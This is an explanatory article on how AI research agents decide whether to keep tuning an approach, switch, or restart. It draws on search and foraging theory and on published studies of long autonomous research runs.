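# How AI research agents persist with failing approaches, abandon promising ones, and use their time

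## What a research agent does on a long task, and what counts as changing course

An AI research agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works in a loop: it writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and decides what to do next. A run can last anywhere from an afternoon to weeks. The agent usually works on machine learning, where every step of an experiment happens on a computer. It might spend a night trying to make a small neural network train better, or it might be given a research question and told to write a paper about it.

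Anyone doing research on a long task has to judge repeatedly whether to continue with an approach or try a different one. Agents make two opposite errors. They keep varying an approach that has stopped improving results, and they drop a promising idea after a single weak test. To spot either error in the record of a run, a reader has to know what the agent does at each step, what it can remember, what resources it has, and what kinds of changes it can make.

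### The loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide that the maker of the Claude models published in September 2025, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). For a research agent the main tools are a file editor and a command line. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, printed their agent's loop as an algorithm, and other research agents follow much the same pattern. Over about ten weeks this agent tried roughly a hundred changes to the design of an image-recognition network. For each one it went through these steps:

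1. Read the task description and the notes on earlier experiments.
2. Propose one change, with a written reason for expecting it to help.
3. Edit the code, and check that the new version stays within the limits on size and computation.
4. Submit the training job and wait.
5. Read the score from the finished job's log and write it into the notes, next to its difference from the best score so far.
6. Decide whether to keep the change, then go back to step 1.

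Safdar and Saadeldin wrote the research brief, decided when to move to a harder problem, stepped in when the agent stalled, and watched the run for an hour or two on active days. The agent chose the experiments and interpreted the results. An agent's *trajectory* is the ordered record of everything it did in one run.

### The scaffold and the context window

A language model by itself only takes in text and puts out text. The *scaffold* is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions, memory and rules for choosing the next step. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It gave the model a Linux machine, the open web, a research log and a readout of the time and money left. It also let the model hand work to *subagents*, which are further copies of a model that each do one job and report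 back.

The same model can behave very differently in different scaffolds. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on the same data-science contests in two scaffolds, Codex and MLEvolve, with twelve hours per run. Codex, OpenAI's command-line agent, edits a single working folder and keeps no history of alternative versions. MLEvolve grows a tree of candidate solutions and keeps several branches active at once. The model changed direction less often than human contestants did when it ran in Codex, and more than twice as often as they did when it ran in MLEvolve.

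Each time the scaffold calls the model, it sends the instructions, the history of the run and the latest output. The most text a model can take into account at one time is its *context window*, measured in *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. Anything outside the window has no influence on the model's next step. During a long run, the window fills with tool results, the model's own reasoning and messages from the user (Isabella He, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, 2026). Models recall a given fact less reliably as the text around it grows, an effect engineers call context rot, so problems start before the window is full. *Beyond Compaction* reports that once the window is full, the session either ends or starts to lose its oldest content without notice.

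The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the model summarizes the history and the run continues in a new window that opens with the summary. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the model keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops repetitive tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that a summary can lose details that turn out to matter later. This could hurt a research run if, for example, "this idea failed when we tried it on a twentieth of the data" were shortened to "this idea failed".

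A *context reset* is more drastic. The agent continues the work in an empty context window and loads only chosen notes or files, so it relies on what it wrote down beforehand. Safdar and Saadeldin required their agent to keep a log with one entry per experiment and to read the whole log at the start of each session. When the log grew too long for the agent to use well, they had it write a short synthesis of its findings to read alongside the log.

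### Three budgets

A research agent uses three resources: tokens, which cost money whenever the model reads or writes; computing time on GPUs, the chips that train neural networks; and wall-clock time, the hours that pass before the deadline. Kirgis and colleagues gave each of their agents six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate credit for renting GPUs. Safdar and Saadeldin's run took about 2,400 GPU-hours and, by their rough estimate, tens of millions of tokens.

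An agent uses up these budgets at different rates, and saving one often means using more of another. Long reasoning uses tokens while the GPUs sit idle. Training uses GPU-hours and clock time, but needs no tokens if the agent stops and waits. Safdar and Saadeldin told their agent to end its turn as soon as it had submitted a job, which mattered a good deal because queues and training took up about 90% of the ten-week run. Running several experiments in parallel saves clock time but not GPU-hours. Running a smaller experiment saves both but gives a less reliable answer.

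An agent can run short of one budget with plenty left in another. Both main runs in Kirgis and colleagues' study ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, although the agents could see their spending and had instructions to use what remained.

### Eight experiments

The terms for changing course are easiest to define with a made-up example. Suppose an agent has 24 GPU-hours to identify bird species from sound recordings. Its score is the share of 1,000 test recordings that it labels correctly.

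| No. | What the agent ran | GPU-hours | Score | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large network, already trained on general audio, adapted to a twentieth of the bird recordings | 0.2 | 61.0% | start |
| 2 | A small network, trained from nothing on all the recordings | 2 | 70.0% | pivot |
| 3 | The small network with a lower learning rate | 2 | 74.0% | tweak |
| 4 | The small network, trained for twice as long | 4 | 74.3% | tweak |
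| 5 | The small network, with noise mixed into the recordings | 2 | 74.2% | tweak |
| 6 | The small network with slightly wider layers | 3 | 74.4% | tweak |
| 7 | An empty project folder, the data prepared afresh, a simple decision-tree model | 0.8 | 66.0% | restart |
| 8 | The large network again, now adapted to all the recordings | 10 | 83.0% | return |

A *tweak* changes settings or details but keeps the main method. Experiments 3 to 6 are all tweaks because they change the learning rate (how far each training step moves the network's parameters), the length of training, the noise and the width of the layers, but keep the same small network as the method. Safdar and Saadeldin's log contains many real examples, such as a higher learning rate or a shorter warm-up at the start of training.

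A *pivot* changes the main method, the way the data is represented, the objective or the question. It can be a very small edit, since an agent can sometimes swap one pretrained network for another by changing a single line of code. Yan and colleagues define it slightly differently, counting an edit as a pivot if it changes the backbone (the main network), the representation, the objective or the validation scheme (how the agent checks its own work). By their definition, an agent that keeps its model and only splits its data differently for checking has pivoted, so pivot counts from different studies may not measure quite the same thing.

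In a *restart*, the agent discards the current approach and begins the project again, as in experiment 7. A pivot usually keeps the surrounding code for loading data and computing the score, but a restart discards it. A restart is easy to confuse with a context reset, which empties the model's context window and can leave every file in place. A restart discards the files, but the model may still have a full record of what went wrong in its context.

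A *return* is a move back to an approach that the agent set aside earlier in the same run, as when experiment 8 goes back to the large network of experiment 1. Yan and colleagues count a version of the code as a return if it resembles some earlier version more than it resembles the one just before it, and if the run reached something dissimilar in between. The last condition excludes a series of small tweaks. Experiment 6 looks a lot like experiment 3, for example, but it is not a return because the agent never left the small network between them.

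Recovering a lost score is different from returning to an earlier approach. The score dipped in experiment 5 and rose to a new best in experiment 6, but the agent achieved this by continuing to tune its current approach. Yan and colleagues measure the two separately because an agent can be good at recovering lost points and still never return to an earlier approach.

Finally, a *plateau* is a stretch of a run in which further experiments bring almost no gain. Experiments 4 to 6 used nine GPU-hours and raised the score from 74.0% to 74.4%, a gain of four recordings out of a thousand that may be luck. Safdar and Saadeldin report a much longer plateau. Their agent's first accepted change added 21 percentage points. Later in the same phase, the agent kept six of 29 consecutive proposals, and those six added an average of 0.17 points each. A plateau doesn't by itself mean the agent has made a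 mistake, because the result of experiment 4 alone can't show that experiments 5 and 6 will also be flat.

### Two errors in one run

*Persisting too long* means continuing with an approach after the evidence shows that it is no longer productive. The invented agent does this only mildly, but thirty more tweaks of the small network would have made it a serious case.

*Early abandonment* means dropping an approach before the evidence against it is strong enough. In experiment 1, the agent gave the large network a twentieth of the data and 0.2 of its 24 GPU-hours, saw 61.0%, and moved on too early. The test was *underpowered*, meaning it was too small to detect a real effect reliably. We know this only because the large network reached 83.0% in experiment 8. If the run had ended earlier, the log would show only one poor score for the large network. Early abandonment is harder to see in a log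 than persistence because it leaves only a line or two instead of a series of flat results.

An agent can abandon promising approaches and persist with a failing one in the same run. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that began with their most ambitious hypothesis, tested it on small datasets with underpowered methods, rejected it, and went on to the next. An agent that works this way rejects its boldest ideas first and settles on one that survives a quick test, often the weakest on its list, with days left to spend on it. In both main runs, the agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first ten hours of the six days, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. One of them, whose task was to detect when incoming tables of data differ from a model's usual data, committed to a paper reporting a negative result and took the draft through ten rounds of automated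 review and revision, receiving a weak reject each time.

This evidence is limited. The two main runs used one model, Claude Opus 4.8, on one research question each, though a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex showed nearly all the same failures. The evidence that the discarded ideas had promise is also indirect. The original researchers found that the agents' early hypotheses resembled the ones they had started with themselves, but that doesn't show those hypotheses would have worked.

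General advice to the agent can therefore backfire. Telling the hypothetical agent to "be more persistent" would have helped it after experiment 1 but harmed it after experiment 4.

### Keep it or undo it

Many scaffolds end each loop with a *commit-or-discard rule*, which keeps a change if it beats the current best result and otherwise undoes it. "Commit" is the term programmers use for saving a version of their code in version control software. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent followed this rule throughout. So does autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model. According to the blog post *karpathy/autoresearch*, each training run lasts exactly five minutes, allowing about twelve experiments an hour and a hundred overnight.

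Under this rule, the bird-song agent would keep experiments 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. It would undo experiment 5, which was 0.1 points worse than experiment 4. It would also undo experiment 7, the restart, because the rule compares its untuned first attempt with a network that has already had four rounds of tuning. The agent would then return the code to its state in experiment 6.

The rule applies to the code but not the notes. In Safdar and Saadeldin's setup, the log kept an entry for every rejected change, so the agent could still read about an old idea and propose it again. But the rule gave it no older version of the code to branch from, which they consider a main reason why their agent stuck to safe changes.

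### What a final score leaves out

Most tests of research agents grade only the final submission. Yan and colleagues point out that this makes two runs with the same score look identical, even if one agent experimented carefully and the other tuned blindly.

If the bird-song agent stopped after experiment 6, its submission would score 74.4%. A second agent might reach the same score after trying three different methods on all the recordings, repeating each to see how much the scores vary by chance, and noting that a large pretrained network deserves a full test next. With ten more GPU-hours, the second agent would very likely reach 83.0%, while the first would probably try another layer width. Two agents could also both finish on 83.0%, where one took the 24 GPU-hours shown in the table above and the other properly tested the large network at the outset and finished in ten.

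Telling such runs apart requires the trajectory, meaning each version of the code with its score, its time, and some account of what changed and why. The recorded reasons may still be unreliable. In Yan and colleagues' data, a language model infers the purpose of each edit from the code, and they use those labels only in broad categories. The trajectory is also needed for research without a numerical score. The experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected both papers, rating one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, but establishing that each agent had settled on its direction within the first hours required reading the logs.

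## When to continue, switch or stop

The outcome of a run can't show whether the agent persisted too long or gave up too early, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly. The decision should be judged by what the agent could expect from each option when it chose. Economists and ecologists worked out most of the theory decades ago, in studies of how firms choose research projects and how birds look for food.

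### Budget already spent

After experiment 6 in the made-up example, the bird-song agent has used 13.2 of its 24 GPU-hours, 13 of them on the small network. It can't get those hours back, so they shouldn't affect what it does next. It should compare its options only by how much each is likely to add from here and how many more GPU-hours each will take.

Economists call unrecoverable spending a *sunk cost*. *Nozick on Sunk Costs* (Steele, 1996) defends the textbook advice to ignore sunk costs against the philosopher Robert Nozick. Steele treats the advice as following from opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. On that view, the cost of a seventh experiment with the small network is the value of the best other use of those hours.

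Time already spent still matters if it reduced the work remaining or produced useful evidence. An agent nine hours into a ten-hour training job should usually let it finish, because one more hour will give it the whole result. The 13 hours spent on the small network produced evidence that further tweaks will add little.

In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody argues against the textbook view that honoring sunk costs is irrational. He says that because people are social creatures, they can reasonably continue a project so that others can tell a plausible story in which the effort wasn't a misfortune. That may excuse some people who honor sunk costs, but an agent that does the same seems unlikely to help whoever pays for the research run, who wants the best result and gains nothing from a log that makes the early choices look wise.

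### Which approach to try first

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a searcher facing closed boxes, each with an unknown reward and its own opening fee. The searcher opens the boxes one at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps only the best reward found. One application is a firm that could develop several technologies for the same job but would use only one. A research agent that tries several methods and submits its best model is in much the same position.

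His solution gives every box a number, its *reservation value* z. This is the reward the searcher would need to have in hand already to be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut. Take an approach that pays R with probability p, pays nothing otherwise, and costs c to try. A searcher who already holds z and tries it can expect −c + pR + (1 − p)z. Setting this equal to z gives

z = R − c/p

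The searcher tries the approach with the highest z first. She stops when the result in hand exceeds the z of everything still untried.

| Approach | Reward R | Probability p | Cost c | Expected net gain alone | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

B looks better on its own, since its expected net gain is twice A's. But A has the higher z, and trying A first is worth more:

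- **A first.** If A succeeds, the agent holds 10 and stops. If A fails, it tries B, which is worth 2.0. The total is −1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.0 = 2.6.
- **B first.** If B succeeds, the agent holds 3. This is less than A's z of 5, so it tries A as well, and it also tries A if B fails. The total is −0.4 + 0.8 × 3.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.52.

The gap of 0.08 arises because an agent that starts with B always ends up paying both fees, while one that starts with A avoids B's fee of 0.4 in the fifth of cases where A succeeds. Skipping B in those cases loses nothing, because A's 10 is more than B's 3.

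An agent that starts with B and stops as soon as B succeeds gets only 2.2. In this example, settling for the safe success loses five times as much as trying the approaches in the wrong order.

No plan earns more on average than starting with A. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of work that followed Weitzman's, describes a proof that caps each reward at its box's reservation value. The expected maximum of the capped rewards is the most any strategy can earn on average. Here the cap lowers A's reward from 10 to 5 and B's from 3 to 2.5, so the maximum is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.6, which is what the agent earns by starting with A.

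An approach's z depends only on that approach, so adding a new idea to the list doesn't change the scores of the old ones. How badly the approach might fail doesn't affect z, because the searcher can always fall back on her best result so far. The rule also favors trying long shots with large rewards early, because a success ends the search. If every approach would give the same reward on success, the rule reduces to trying the one with the highest probability of success per unit of resources spent.

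Sunk costs also don't affect the decision under Weitzman's rule, because the next move depends only on the best result so far and the boxes still unopened.

### What a failed test shows

The reservation value is calculated from a probability that experiments change. How far a failure should lower that probability depends on the test's *power*, the chance that a good idea passes.

Suppose an agent gives an idea a 30% chance of being a real improvement, and its test has a *false-positive rate* of 0.05, meaning that 5% of useless ideas pass. Out of 1,000 ideas like this, 300 are good and 700 are useless. With a power of 0.4, 180 of the good ideas fail along with 665 of the useless ones. So 180 of the 845 failures are good ideas, and an idea that fails still has a 21% chance of being good. With a power of 0.9, only 30 good ideas fail, and the chance drops to 30 in 695, or 4%. In general, for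 a prior probability p,

chance that a failed idea is good = p(1 − power) / [p(1 − power) + (1 − p)(1 − false-positive rate)]

After experiment 6, the bird-song agent's best result is 74.4%. Suppose the large network will reach 83.0% if it works, and the agent's owner would give up a tenth of a percentage point to save one GPU-hour. A full test takes ten GPU-hours, which counts as a loss of one point, so z = 83 − 1/p, where p is the probability that the network works. If p is 21%, z is about 78%, well above 74.4%, and the agent should run the full test. If p is 4%, z is under 60% and the agent should drop the idea. The break-even probability is about 12%.

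A weak test can be worse than no test if the agent treats the result as final. The table compares three plans, starting from the 30% prior and assuming that a full test always shows whether the network works. Each pilot has a false-positive rate of 0.05.

| Plan | Chance of ending with the large network | Expected GPU-hours | Expected net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the full test at once | 30% | 10 | 1.58 |
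| Weak pilot (power 0.4, 0.2 GPU-hours), full test only if it passes | 12% | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Strong pilot (power 0.9, 1 GPU-hour), full test only if it passes | 27% | 4.05 | 1.92 |

The weak pilot saves the most compute but has the lowest payoff, because it usually leads the agent to discard a good network. If compute cost about twice as much, the weak pilot would beat going straight to the full test, though the strong pilot would still be best. An agent that rejects ideas on weak tests, as Kirgis and colleagues observed, is following the weak-pilot strategy in the middle row.

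Repeating a weak test helps only if the repeats are independent. Five independent failures at a power of 0.4 would bring the 30% down to about 4%, the same as one failure at a power of 0.9. But five runs on the same twentieth of the recordings are far from independent, because if the large network needs more data, all five will fail for that reason.

### When the gains from an approach shrink

Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals everything in it at once. Tuning a network is more like picking berries from a bush, where the first handfuls come quickly and later ones take longer. Ecologists call such a place a *patch* and study how long an animal should stay before moving to the next.

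The ecologist Eric Charnov answered this in 1976 with the *marginal value theorem*: leave when the current rate of gain in the patch falls to the average rate available in the habitat as a whole. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, give the formal version. Let F(t) be the total gained after a time t in a patch and T the time needed to reach the next one. If all patches are alike, the best leaving time t* satisfies

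F′(t*) = F(t*) / (T + t*)

The left side is the current rate of gain. The right side is the average over a full cycle, including the travel.

For an agent, travel time is the time spent setting up a new approach. Suppose every approach starts by adding 4 points an hour, its rate halves each hour, and a new one takes 2 hours 20 minutes to set up. The agent should leave after two hours, when the rate has fallen to 1 point an hour. By then it has gained about 4.3 points in a cycle of about 4.3 hours, so the average is also 1 point an hour. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* gives the best time to leave under this kind of decline as t* = ln(r₀/ρ*)/g, where r₀ is the starting rate, ρ* the best average rate and g the speed of decay. With r₀ = 4, ρ* = 1 and g = 0.69, t* is also two hours.

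If set-up took only 20 minutes, the best time to leave would be after about 53 minutes, and the average would rise to nearly 2.2 points an hour. An agent that can switch quickly should therefore switch sooner, and ten tweaks in a row may be too many in one scaffold but reasonable in another where switching takes longer. In *Foraging Theory*, a review of work on feeding animals, Stephens (1990) reports that in almost every case biologists have studied, animals stay longer in a patch when the next one takes longer to reach.

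When to leave an approach depends as much on the alternatives as on the approach itself. Calcagno and colleagues prove that improving one type of patch shortens the optimal time to spend in every other type. So if someone releases a much better pretrained audio network mid-run, the agent should drop its small network earlier than planned, even though the small network hasn't changed.

The theorem gives a condition that the best leaving time satisfies, but not a procedure for finding that time. Stephens stresses this difference and notes that the model assumes a forager who knows the gain curve in advance and learns nothing along the way. A literal rule, "leave when the score stops rising", would make an agent abandon any approach whose gains come late. The large network, for example, gains nothing for ten hours and then, if it works, 8.6 points at once.

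*A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy* (Green, 2004) handles this by having the forager stay if some plan from that point on has a higher ratio of expected further gain to expected further time than the best long-run average. The bird-song agent's last three tweaks gained only about 0.04 points an hour. At a 21% chance of success, the full test of the large network has an expected gain of about 1.8 points in ten hours, or 0.18 an hour, roughly four times as much. By that comparison, the agent already had reason to leave its current approach after experiment 4, when four GPU-hours had produced 0.3 points.

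Stephens distinguishes leaving a patch because its returns have declined from leaving because time there has revealed that it was poor from the start, a reason the ecologist Allan Oaten described in 1977. A small network that improved quickly and then plateaued is an example of decline. A new method with a bad first score might be a poor patch, or the agent may not have tried it long enough to know. Green points out that a forager may do well to stay in a patch that seems poor, especially at the beginning, because staying reveals how good it is.

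### Starting over

On some tasks, a program searching for a solution makes no gradual gains and has nothing until it finds one. The time it needs is often *heavy-tailed*, meaning that most attempts finish quickly but a few take extremely long and dominate the average.

Suppose an attempt finishes in one hour with probability one half and otherwise takes 100 hours. An agent that always waits needs 50.5 hours on average, while one that abandons any attempt unfinished after one hour and starts afresh needs two. But an agent usually won't know that one hour is the right cutoff, which this strategy requires.

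The computer scientists Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman solved the case where the best cutoff is unknown in 1993. Their schedule runs attempts of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Whenever two attempts of one length have failed, an attempt of twice that length follows. After these fifteen attempts, the program has divided its time equally among the four lengths, with eight units on each.

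*Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025), which applies restarts to the search for a robot's path, states that if the best possible timetable takes an expected time O, this one takes a time proportional to O log O. In the worst case, no strategy that starts without knowing the distribution of run times can do better. The log O factor grows slowly. In base two, it is 4 when O is 16 hours and 8 when O is 256 hours.

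Restarting saves time only when an attempt that has already run long is likely to need more time than a fresh one. Restarting a ten-hour training job after nine hours would waste time, because it is nearly done. The theory also applies only to tasks with a clear finish, such as making a program pass its tests, and not to tasks like writing a good paper. Finally, fresh attempts must differ from each other. A language model given the same instructions twice may well start with the same idea and get stuck in the same place.

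### Where the rules break down

Weitzman listed the assumptions of his rule, and several of them don't hold in research. He still thought any good search policy would include something like the rule, though he admitted this might be wishful thinking.

The most obvious problem is that the agent has to estimate p, and the reservation value z is very sensitive to p when p is small. Approach A ranks above B only while its chance of success is above 0.13, so an agent that estimates 0.2 will rank them wrongly if its estimate is more than 0.07 too high. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that simple reservation values still give the best strategy for a large class of ways of learning the odds during the search.

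Earlier tries give a rough estimate of the chance that the next one will succeed. If every success rate seemed equally likely at the outset, that chance after x successes in t tries is (x + 1)/(t + 2), a formula that Green gives for foragers. It yields 20% after three straight failures, 8% after ten and 3% after thirty. For the plateau in Safdar and Saadeldin's run, which had six successes in 29 tries, it gives 23%. At the average gain there, the next proposal is worth about 0.04 points. That is probably too high, because the formula assumes a constant success rate and the rate usually falls during a plateau.

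Correlation between approaches is a bigger problem. Suppose A has a sibling, A2, with the same reward of 10 and the same cost of 1. Both rest on a shared premise that has a 40% chance of being true, and if it is true, each works with probability one half. Each starts with p = 0.2 and z = 5. If A fails, the chance that the premise is true falls to 25%, A2's chance of success falls to 0.125, and its z falls to 2. The agent should then try B, whose z is 2.5. An agent that treats A2 as independent of A will still score it at 5 and try it before B. With a dozen siblings, this mistake leads to a long run of tweaks, each of which looked like a good bet when the agent chose it.

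*Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts the rule by recomputing the scores after every opening. One version updates the searcher's beliefs with the exact value found, and another uses only the fact that it wasn't good enough to stop. An agent whose notes record only the word "failed" can use only the second version. Weitzman suggests that, other things equal, it is better to start with a box whose reward is closely correlated with the others, because the searcher also learns about them, though he saw no simple rule for this.

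Work on one approach can also reduce the work another needs. His boxes have fixed fees, but an agent that tries B first may write the data-loading code that A will need. A's lead over B was only 0.08, so B is the better start if it cuts A's cost by more than 8%. This favors trying something quick and simple first, even when a bolder idea has the higher z.

Deadlines can also reverse the order. If the agent has time for only one approach, it should pick B, whose expected net gain is 2.0 against A's 1.0. The same happens in Weitzman's own example, where a firm can develop a safe technology, worth 55.5 if it is the only one tried, or a long shot, worth 19.7. If the firm can try both, starting with the long shot is slightly better (56.3 against 55.9), but if it can try only one, it should choose the safe technology.

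An agent working to a deadline can also lose an option by spending time on something else. After experiment 6 the bird-song agent has 10.8 GPU-hours left, and the full test of the large network needs ten. One more two-hour tweak would leave too little time for that test, which is a much greater loss than the two hours themselves.

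## Recognising a run that keeps varying one failing approach

The rules for leaving an approach need numbers that nobody has during a run, such as the chance that the next idea will work. But a supervisor does have the log. Safdar and Saadeldin published their log with a row for every experiment, so a reader can examine a real plateau, including the points where it would have been easy to misjudge.

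### Ten weeks on one network

Their agent had to design a vision transformer, a neural network that recognizes images using an operation called attention. Attention normally compares regions of an image, but here it could compare only channels, the separate sets of features the network computes over the whole image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this constraint partly so that the agent couldn't simply copy published recipes, most of which cover ordinary attention. Each experiment changed one thing, and a typical training job took about two and a half hours.

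The agent began on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Its first 42 experiments fall into three stretches:

| Experiments | What the agent was changing | Changes kept | Average gain per kept change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Basic parts of the network | 4 of 6 (67%) | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | Training settings, number of stages | 5 of 7 (71%) | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | More settings and layouts | 6 of 29 (21%) | 0.17 points |

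Almost all of the gain in the first stretch came from experiment 1, which added a small feed-forward network to every attention block and raised accuracy from 69.67% to 91.08%. Those 21.41 points were about 80% of the 26.92 that the agent gained on CIFAR-10 over the whole run. The edit changed only one setting in a configuration file, so anyone judging boldness by the size of the edit would have considered it a minor tweak.

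Progress in the third stretch, the plateau, was uneven. The first seven experiments all failed. The eighth switched off two methods that blend training images together and gained 0.68 points, more than two-thirds of the stretch's total gain. A supervisor who had stopped the agent after those seven failures would have lost that gain. After experiment 23, though, 19 more experiments added only 0.18 points in total, and the last twelve all failed.

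Even the 0.18 points may be partly luck. One of the kept changes gained 0.01 points, which is one image out of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set, and Safdar and Saadeldin didn't rerun every accepted change to see how much scores vary by chance. A commit-or-discard rule will keep some useless changes. If no change has any effect and scores differ only by luck, the second result beats the first with probability 1/2, the third beats both with probability 1/3, and so on, so the expected number kept out of 19 changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 2.6. The agent kept four. Several of the 19 changes clearly did harm, so luck alone would probably have led the agent to keep fewer than 2.6. Still, an occasional tiny gain is weak evidence that an approach can still produce improvements.

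The agent never declared the plateau over. Safdar and Saadeldin ended it by giving the agent tools for searching papers and code, letting it change the code itself, and requiring it to cite a source for each proposal or label the proposal as its own extrapolation. The share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose by another 1.49 points over the next 21 experiments. They conclude that an agent's productivity on long projects depends most on which actions it can take.

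We can't tell from this run which of the three interventions helped, because they all came at the same time, as Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge. Their record also lists code changes as newly permitted at that point, although the agent had already made two. So the agent may have spent 29 experiments on settings partly because its instructions left it little else to do. A supervisor who sees a long series of tweaks should check whether the instructions allow anything else.

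### The closing episode

The final phase moved to ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. By then the research brief required bold structural ideas and listed five example directions. The agent made eighteen proposals and kept two. The second, adapted from a published design called Linformer, changed the attention in the network's last stage to a *low-rank* version, which compresses the channels into a smaller set before comparing them. Accuracy rose to 77.91%, 0.26 points above the phase's starting network. The new network also had about a fifth more parameters, so its size may explain some of the gain.

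The next five experiments all modified the low-rank block. The agent varied the amount of compression from stage to stage, then from block to block, then kept only some of the compressed channels, then added an uncompressed path alongside, then swapped the function that turns comparison scores into weights. All five scored 0.13 to 0.37 points below the best network so far. During this stretch the agent wrote notes such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", and on the next turn proposed another variant of the same block.

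In the sixth experiment, the agent did try a different operator. The experiment crashed at the start, and the agent diagnosed the fault and made a one-line fix. The experiment then scored 0.52 points below the champion, and Safdar and Saadeldin ended the run.

Five failures are weak evidence that an approach is exhausted, since the plateau on CIFAR-10 began with seven before a real gain. A stronger sign is that the agent's experiments didn't match its notes. It had already concluded that it should leave the approach, so better reasoning about when to leave wouldn't have helped. Safdar and Saadeldin think the agent didn't follow its own instruction because it was more strongly drawn to a small change that was easy to evaluate.

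They describe two habits in the later phases. After a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several experiments, even when the workflow allowed another bold attempt, and it resumed bold proposals only when a person prompted it. They don't count how often this happened, and the worst failure in the log doesn't fit the pattern neatly. In that case, a new attention mechanism scored 14.72 points below the baseline on ImageNet-1K, but the next experiment tried the Linformer idea for the first time and succeeded. The agent then spent most of its remaining experiments elaborating on that success.

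The agent also never went back to a branch it had discarded. In the second and third phases, it wrote every proposal as an extension of the current champion. It did retry old ideas, but always on the latest network. For example, blending training images had hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points when the agent retried it on the harder CIFAR-100.

### Does the commit-or-discard rule cause this?

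Safdar and Saadeldin argue that most of the narrowing came from their own workflow. *Greedy hill-climbing* is a search method that tries one small change at a time, keeps it if the result improves, and otherwise reverts it. It can get stuck where no small change helps, even if a very different design would do better. A workflow with a commit-or-discard rule, a single working copy of the code and one job at a time amounts to the same procedure. The agent can't develop several designs in parallel or branch from an earlier one. It also can't discover pairs of changes that work only together. If wider layers lose 0.2 points alone and stronger regularization loses 0.1, but the two together gain 0.5, the agent discards each in turn and never tests the pair.

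As evidence, they cite the jump in code changes when the instructions changed but the model didn't. They also cite the agent's occasional contingency plans to retry from an earlier branch, which the workflow did not allow. They attribute the retreat after bold failures, and a reliance on a few familiar papers, to the model itself. They describe this division as qualitative.

The argument explains the missing returns better than it explains the small steps. The rule decides which changes the agent keeps, but doesn't limit how far the next proposal may depart from the champion. A bold change does start at a disadvantage against a well-tuned champion, as the bird-song agent's restart did, but the agent could have proposed a different operator at any point in those five experiments. The jump to 76% is also weak evidence against the rule, because the rule was in force before and after it. The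 jump does show that instructions and permissions matter. Testing the rule would take several runs on the same problem, some with it and some without, and Safdar and Saadeldin had one run of one agent. They also had no human researcher working on the same problem for comparison, so the plateau may be partly due to a design with little left to improve.

A keep-if-better rule can also keep the wrong candidate. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, had an agent improve a model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. Two of its candidates scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference within the noise. The higher scorer lowered the score for boreal forest by 0.086, while the other lowered it by only 0.004. A keep-if-better rule would have kept the higher scorer, and every later tweak would have built on a model that was much worse on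 boreal forest. Srinivasan and Paragiri present this as one clean case. In their other runs, too, nearly all serious candidates scored within noise of the baseline, as happens with any agent on a plateau.

### Narrowing in other long runs

In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026) of Nokia Bell Labs gave agents a practical retrieval problem. Given an engineer's ticket about a telecom network fault, the system should find earlier documents about the same fault among roughly half a million. The main score, Recall@1, is the share of test tickets for which the first document returned is correct. They ran eight campaigns with three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B). Five campaigns used a single agent in a loop like Karpathy's autoresearch, and three used a team of agents.

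The best campaign reached 0.343 with one fine-tuned model, which beat a human-built single model (0.200) and a human-built combination of several models (0.251), but not the company's best system (0.380). The company's system also uses a second model to reorder the search results, and it trains on extra data written by a language model. No agent in any of the eight campaigns tried reordering results, generating training data or combining models, although the instructions in three campaigns described these techniques. Instead, the agents changed settings, often arbitrarily. They lengthened training from one pass over the data to two without looking at the loss curve, and raised the maximum document length from 256 to 384 tokens without checking how long the documents were.

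Running more experiments didn't help. The longest campaign ran 132 experiments and scored 0.265, while the best campaign ran 17. Min and colleagues conclude that using a team or a single agent made little difference, yet all three teams scored below all five single agents. The teams started from a different pretrained model, and both teams and single agents rarely proposed replacing the model they were given. The starting model may have limited how well each campaign could score, however much the agents tuned it. This is only a plausible reading, because the campaigns differed in other ways and there were only three teams.

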